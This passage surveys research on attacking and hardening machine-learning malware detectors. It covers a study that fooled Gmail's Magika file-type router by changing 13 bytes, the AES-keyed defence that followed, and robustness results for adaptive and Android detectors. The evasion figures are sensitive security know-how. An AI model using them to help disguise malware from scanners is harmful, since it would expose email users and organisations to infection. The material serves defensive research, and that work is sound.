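Rewriting combines removal and addition. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2021) proposes a second guarantee, called stability, for features that an attacker can easily replace. Stability limits how much the score can change for each feature replaced. If the limit is 0.5 and a file scores 2 above the threshold, the attacker has to replace at least four features. This is a limit on the slope, with distance measured by the number of changed features, so unlike monotonicity, stability again requires a budget for the attacker's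 changes.

Like monotonicity, stability holds for every possible input, not only for files similar to the training data, which is useful because malware keeps changing. To enforce such properties, Chen and colleagues use a program that searches for a pair of inputs that violates one. They retrain the classifier with that pair as a constraint, and repeat until the program proves that no such pair exists. A classifier for spam accounts on Twitter that satisfied five properties at once had a 5.4 per cent lower detection rate and a 0.1 per cent higher false-alarm rate than an ordinary tree ensemble. They also tested the method on spam links and on websites that secretly mine cryptocurrency, but not on malware files.

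## Attack tests on malware detectors, including one used by Gmail

Gmail uses a small neural network called Magika to help decide which malware scanner should examine an attachment. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) found that changing 13 bytes of a file made Magika mislabel it in 90 per cent of cases. They then designed a defence, which Google has deployed. Changing 50 bytes fooled the defended version in 20 per cent of cases. The two success rates are not directly comparable, because the attackers had different knowledge. They report that the defence did not increase the size of the network.

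### What Magika does

Magika identifies a file's type, such as PDF or JavaScript, from its contents, but does not detect malware itself. Gmail needs it because its most thorough scanners each handle one kind of file and need too much computation to run on every file. Gmail first runs a quick check for known malware, then uses Magika and other file-type checks to choose a specialised scanner. If Magika mistakes a PDF for a Windows program, the file may never reach the PDF scanner.

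Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues (2024) describe the first version in *Magika*. It reads 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of a file of any length, and classifies the file as one of 113 types. They trained it on 24 million files from GitHub and VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. Its average F1 on new files is 99 per cent. They excluded every VirusTotal file that any antivirus product had flagged, because malware is more likely to disguise its type. The network that routes malware in Gmail therefore learned mostly from harmless files, and they warned that attackers might be able to fool it.

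### Thirteen bytes

Nasr and colleagues tested 1,130 files, ten of each type. They had Magika's exact weights, because Google had published them and Gmail was running the same version. They first allowed changes to any of the 1,536 bytes that Magika reads, even if the file no longer worked. Changing five bytes was then enough to change the label of 90 per cent of the files.

Next they tested seven common formats, including PDFs, Word documents and Linux programs, and allowed only changes that preserved the file's format and function. This raised the number of changed bytes needed for 90 per cent success to 13. With no limit on changed bytes, the attack succeeded on every file.

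Thirteen bytes are about 0.8 per cent of what Magika reads. Like Gimenez and colleagues, Nasr and colleagues don't think the size of a change really limits malware authors. They count bytes to compare how difficult different attacks are.

The 90 per cent is the rate at which Magika chose the wrong label, not the share of malware that would reach an inbox. To test Gmail as a whole, Nasr and colleagues sent one altered malicious PDF, with the Gmail team's permission and using only their own accounts. They had picked a PDF that popular antivirus products did not detect. The altered file also had to get past Gmail's other file-type checks, and it was delivered. This proves that the weakness was real, but one delivery is not enough to calculate a success rate for the whole system.

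### A defence with a secret key

Gmail could stop using the published weights, but attackers could still train their own copies of Magika using public code and similar files. A file altered to fool the copies may also fool Gmail's private version. Nasr and colleagues tested six defences against such attackers.

| Defence | Result against attackers with their own copies | Accuracy on unaltered files |
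| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrain from new random weights | 35 per cent success with 10 bytes and one copy, and much more with many copies | Little or no loss |
| Use a different network design | Lower success with one copy, but more copies help | Little or no loss |
| Keep secret which bytes the network reads | Above 90 per cent success with enough copies | Little or no loss |
| Train the public model to react differently from the private one | Lower success with one copy, but more copies help | Little or no loss |
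| Adversarial training | Nearly 100 per cent success once changes exceed the training budget | 97 per cent when training allows 10 changed bytes, below 90 per cent at 15 |
| Scramble the input with a secret key | 20 per cent success with 50 bytes and 512 copies | Small loss |

Google deployed the last one, which divides the 1,536 bytes into blocks of 16 and applies one round of AES, a standard encryption method, before the network reads them. The network learns to recognise file types from the scrambled bytes. Attackers can train copies with their own keys, but changes that fool those copies rarely fool a network with a different key. More rounds would hide more, but they also remove the patterns the network relies on, so accuracy drops sharply. One round adds less than a microsecond per file.

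The scrambling has no trained parameters, and the network still reads 1,536 bytes. There is also no reason to think it widens the margins. AES spreads each changed byte over several others, which could make the label more sensitive to a change. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with the key and the weights could still succeed, and that changing many bytes at random also sometimes fools the network. Files that fool Gmail's model with few changes probably still exist, but they are harder to find. The theorems about slope and margins concern whether such files exist, so they can't be used to predict how well this defence works.

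Part of the improvement comes from no longer using public weights. For an attacker with one copy, retraining alone cut the success rate with 10 bytes from about 90 to 35 per cent. The drop from 90 per cent at 13 bytes to 20 per cent at 50 therefore reflects both the key and the change in what the attacker knows.

Of the six defences, adversarial training aims most directly to widen margins, and it reduced accuracy the most. The private model in that test had the same design as the public one. A larger network might have kept more of its accuracy, as larger image classifiers often do under adversarial training, but Nasr and colleagues did not try one. The attackers' copies varied in depth and layer width, but the study includes no robustness results by size.

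### Magika and the nd formula

Fratantonio and colleagues don't give a total, but the layer sizes they list add up to about 259,000 parameters. About 33,000 turn each byte into 128 numbers, 197,000 process the file in groups of four bytes, and 29,000 classify its type. At 32 bits each, the parameters take up 1.04 megabytes, matching the stated size of 1 megabyte.

With 24 million training files (n) and 1,536 input bytes (d), nd is 36.9 billion, about 142,000 times the number of parameters in Magika. The classical count of one parameter per example is 93 times Magika's number. Magika could not have memorised arbitrary labels for its training files, because storing one of 113 types for each file takes about 164 million bits and its weights hold 8.3 million. It is accurate because a file's contents largely determine its type, so a small set of rules works for millions of files. Bubeck and Sellke's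 theorem requires extra parameters only for fitting the labels that the contents can't predict.

The theorem's constants make the comparison even less informative. Suppose Magika only had to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a file is a PDF, and that 1 per cent of the labels were wrong and the network fitted them all. At L = 1, Bubeck and Sellke's simplest version then requires a log N of about 5,900, which a network with 270 parameters can reach. Magika has nearly a thousand times as many parameters. Its size is far above what the theorem can prove necessary and far below nd, so we can't use the comparison to judge whether a larger network would have withstood the 13-byte attack.

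Magika has grown since then. According to Google's *Magika* project page, the current model takes up a few megabytes, and Google trained and evaluated it on about 100 million files. It also recognises more than 200 file types, so its growth is not evidence that robustness requires a larger model.

### A detector that adapts to new malware

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) tests a detector that retrains every month. The detector converts each Windows program into an image and classifies it with ResNet-18, a standard network with about 11 million parameters. Each update uses roughly 10,000 files, consisting of a fixed set of older files and 500 recent ones. The network has about a thousand parameters per training file.

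The tests used two attacks. In the first, the attacker knows the whole network and may change every pixel by up to 2/255 or 8/255 of its range. The altered image does not have to correspond to a working program, so this attack is more a test of the network than a realistic imitation of a malware author. In the second, the attacker rewrites the program itself without changing what it does. This attacker sees only the detector's score and may increase the file's size by at most 5 per cent.

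The table shows results for five of the nine tested versions, averaged over five months and three false-alarm settings. "Old" and "new" refer to the two groups of training files.

| Training | Pixel attack at 8/255 succeeds (%) | Program rewriting succeeds (%) | Unaltered malware detected (%) | Hours per update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 100 | 12.9 | 70.3 | 0.24 |
| Pixel changes up to 2/255, old and new | 75.9 | 13.8 | 66.6 | 0.90 |
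| Pixel changes up to 8/255, old and new | 12.1 | 10.2 | 57.5 | 0.90 |
| Rewritten programs, new only | 100 | 5.1 | 70.0 | 0.76 |
| Rewritten programs, old and new | 100 | 3.2 | 31.3 | 18.40 |

The pixel attack succeeded every time against the ordinary version, even at 2/255, although the model had a thousand parameters per file. Training at 2/255 cut the attack's success rate at that budget to 3.2 per cent, but attacks at 8/255 still succeeded 75.9 per cent of the time. Training at 8/255 reduced that figure to 12.1 per cent, and the models trained this way generally withstood attacks at 2/255 too.

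The larger training budget lowered the detection of unaltered malware from 66.6 to 57.5 per cent. All nine versions use ResNet-18, so the experiment measures how much detection a network of fixed size loses with a larger budget, but not how much larger a network would have to be to withstand 8/255 and still detect 66.6 per cent. Li and colleagues compared ten configurations before the main tests, including other convolutional networks, but they chose among them by accuracy on unaltered files and give no attack results for the ones they rejected.

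Training on pixel changes did little to prevent attacks that rewrite the program, and training on rewritten programs gave no protection against pixel changes. Also training on rewritten versions of the older files reduced successful rewriting attacks by only another two percentage points, and the detector then missed more than two thirds of unaltered malware.

These success rates may be lower than they would be for malware in general. To compare the nine versions fairly, Li and colleagues attacked only files that all of them detected, between 54 and 541 for each combination of month and false-alarm setting. These are the files that the detectors recognise most easily.

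The ordinary detector was already fairly resistant to program rewriting. The same attack succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on MalConv, the network that reads raw bytes. Li and colleagues suggest that ResNet-18 ignores small, local changes in an image, but they do not test this explanation. The two detectors differ in input, design and training as well as size, so the comparison provides little evidence that more parameters helped.

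### Android detectors and the choice of training attack

Adversarial training requires many choices besides the budget. Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, trained more than 1,000 Android detectors to compare these choices. They used linear rules, decision trees and neural networks, with two collections of apps and two sets of yes-or-no features, one of 10,000 features and one of 379. The budget is measured in changed features.

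The researchers tested the detectors with two attacks that produce realistic apps. In one, the attacker knows everything about the detector, and in the other, the attacker can only query it. For training, they mostly used faster attacks that change an app's features directly, even if no real app could have the resulting features.

With the 379 features, training a neural network against the stronger of the fast attacks at a budget of 90 lowered its F1 only slightly, from 82.8 to 81.5 per cent. The linear rule's F1 fell from 71.3 to 51.8 per cent at a budget of only 25, and the tree's fell from 79.5 to 63.8 per cent at 75. A linear rule has a single flat boundary, so moving it to catch altered malware also changes how it classifies many ordinary apps.

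This fits the idea that robustness needs a more complex model, but it doesn't isolate the number of parameters. Bostani and colleagues compared three kinds of model and did not vary the width or depth of the neural network. In one case, a smaller input layer went with greater robustness. Against the attacker with full knowledge, adversarial training prevented more than half of the attack's successes in 17 of 20 networks with 379 features, compared with 12 of 20 with 10,000. For example, raising robust accuracy from 20 to 60 per cent prevents half of an attack's successes, because its success rate falls from 80 to 40 per cent.

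With the same number of units, the first layer needs about 26 times fewer weights for 379 features than for 10,000. Using fewer features also lowers nd, so the result agrees with the direction of the formula. But the two sets describe different properties of an app, and changing 50 features out of 379 is a different task from changing 50 out of 10,000. Before any adversarial training, the network's F1 was also lower with the smaller set, at 82.8 per cent compared with 88.9 per cent.

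Bostani and colleagues also checked whether classifiers with smoother decision boundaries were more robust. They measured roughness by how often random changes within a budget altered the verdict. When they raised the training budget of one tree from 50 to 55, its roughness fell slightly, from 0.16 to 0.13, but its robust accuracy dropped from 58.1 to 18.8 per cent. This suggests that average smoothness is not a reliable substitute for an attack test, although roughness is not the same measure as the Lipschitz constant.

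### Training with realistic changes

Training on realistic attacks had less predictable effects. With 10,000 features, training a neural network against the attacker with full knowledge raised its robust accuracy by 63.6 percentage points against that attacker, but by only 0.3 points against the attacker that could only query the network. Training on one of the unrealistic attacks worked better overall, raising robust accuracy by 59.3 points against the first attacker and 48.4 points against the second. With 379 features, training against the querying attacker protected the network well against both.

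*How to Train your Antivirus* gives stronger evidence that hardening works against realistic changes. It hardens a machine-learning component that reads reports of what a program does when it runs, and that is part of a commercial antivirus product. The training attacks only make changes that someone with the compiled program could make without breaking it. These attacks succeeded nearly every time before hardening, and almost never after several rounds of attack and retraining.

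The two findings are compatible, because the near-zero rate applies to the kinds of change that the training covered. *How to Train your Antivirus* itself warns that adversarial training can reduce robustness to other attacks. This doesn't matter much if its list of possible changes is complete, but the near-zero rate no longer describes the risk if attackers find a change missing from the list.

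Training on realistic examples is also slow. Bostani and colleagues needed about a second to make each one, even after simplifying the process, compared with less than a tenth of a second for the fast attacks. One pass through the training data could take 15 hours.

### Certificates from repeated votes

Smoothing can give an ordinary classifier certificates. The classifier labels many reduced or randomly altered versions of a file, and the majority vote decides the result. A change to the file that can affect only a few of the votes can't reverse a large majority.

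Suppose a network like Magika receives only 30 of its usual 1,536 bytes for each vote, chosen at random. If an attacker replaces 13 bytes, about 77 per cent of all possible selections contain none of them, so the attack can change at most about 23 per cent of the votes. If 80 per cent of selections originally give the label PDF, at least 57 per cent still do after any such attack, and PDF remains the majority label. A file is certified against 13 changed bytes whenever more than about 73 per cent of selections originally give the same label.

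If 50 bytes are changed, about 63 per cent of selections include at least one of them, so no file can earn a certificate. A certificate would be possible only if each vote used at most 20 bytes and nearly 99 per cent of the selections agreed. The number of files that would qualify and the accuracy of the votes both depend on how well a few scattered bytes identify a file, which this calculation doesn't measure.

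Smoothing needs no extra parameters because it runs the same network once for each vote, but the repeated runs take time. At Magika's measured speed of 5.77 milliseconds per run, a thousand votes would take nearly six seconds per file, although a network that reads only 30 bytes could be faster. Fewer votes would take less time but give a less certain estimate of the true share.

Another version of smoothing divides the file into fixed pieces, has the network classify each piece once, and takes a majority vote. If 20 of 24 pieces are voted malicious, an attacker can completely rewrite any seven and still leave at least 13 malicious votes, which is a majority. Each vote covers only a small part of the file, so the total computation need not rise much. However, the guarantee holds only if there is a limit on how much the attacker can add, since extra pieces bring extra votes. Monotone detectors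 need no such limit, as long as the attacker only adds features.

### Speed, memory and false alarms

Fratantonio and colleagues required Magika to classify each file in less than 10 milliseconds on a single processor without a graphics card. It takes 5.77 milliseconds per file when processing files in bulk. Version 1.0 handles nearly 1,000 files per second on a recent laptop using several processor cores, according to Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025).

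Google's services use Magika on hundreds of billions of files a week. At 5.77 milliseconds per file, every hundred billion files occupy about 950 processors for the whole week. A network a hundred times slower would need about 95,000. Gmail runs quick checks before specialised scanners, which avoids that much computation for every attachment but makes the whole system depend on the router.

Memory is a tighter limit on a personal computer than in a data centre. Fratantonio and colleagues wanted the same model to work as a command-line tool, and they have a prototype that runs in a web browser. A model with nd parameters would need about 147 gigabytes at 32 bits per parameter, compared with Magika's 1 megabyte. It would be impractical for these uses even if it were more robust.

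False alarms limit how readily a detector can flag files. Li and colleagues tested false-alarm rates of 0.5, 1 and 2 per cent. They call these rates typical for malware detectors but cite no operator. On a hundred billion harmless files a week, even the lowest rate would produce 500 million false alarms, so a detector with that rate would be usable only on far fewer files or with further checks. Magika has a related problem with wrong labels. To limit them, its designers set a separate confidence threshold for each file type, aiming for 99 per cent of labels to be right. Magika returns a generic label when no type meets its threshold.

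### Malware that keeps changing

In the collection Li and colleagues used, between 27 and 50 per cent of each month's malware families had not appeared the month before. A detector that is robust on last month's files may not even recognise this month's unaltered ones. The monthly updates also need labels, which come from experts or slow automated analysis. With fewer than 500 labelled recent files, the threshold needed for a low false-alarm rate became so high that the detector was unusable.

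Any defence that relies on training has to fit into this cycle. For Li and colleagues' detector, training on pixel changes took about four times as long as ordinary training, and training on rewritten versions of both old and new programs took 77 times as long. A larger network would make each update take longer. Even without adversarial training, training Magika for 30 passes through its 24 million files took nearly seven days on one graphics card.
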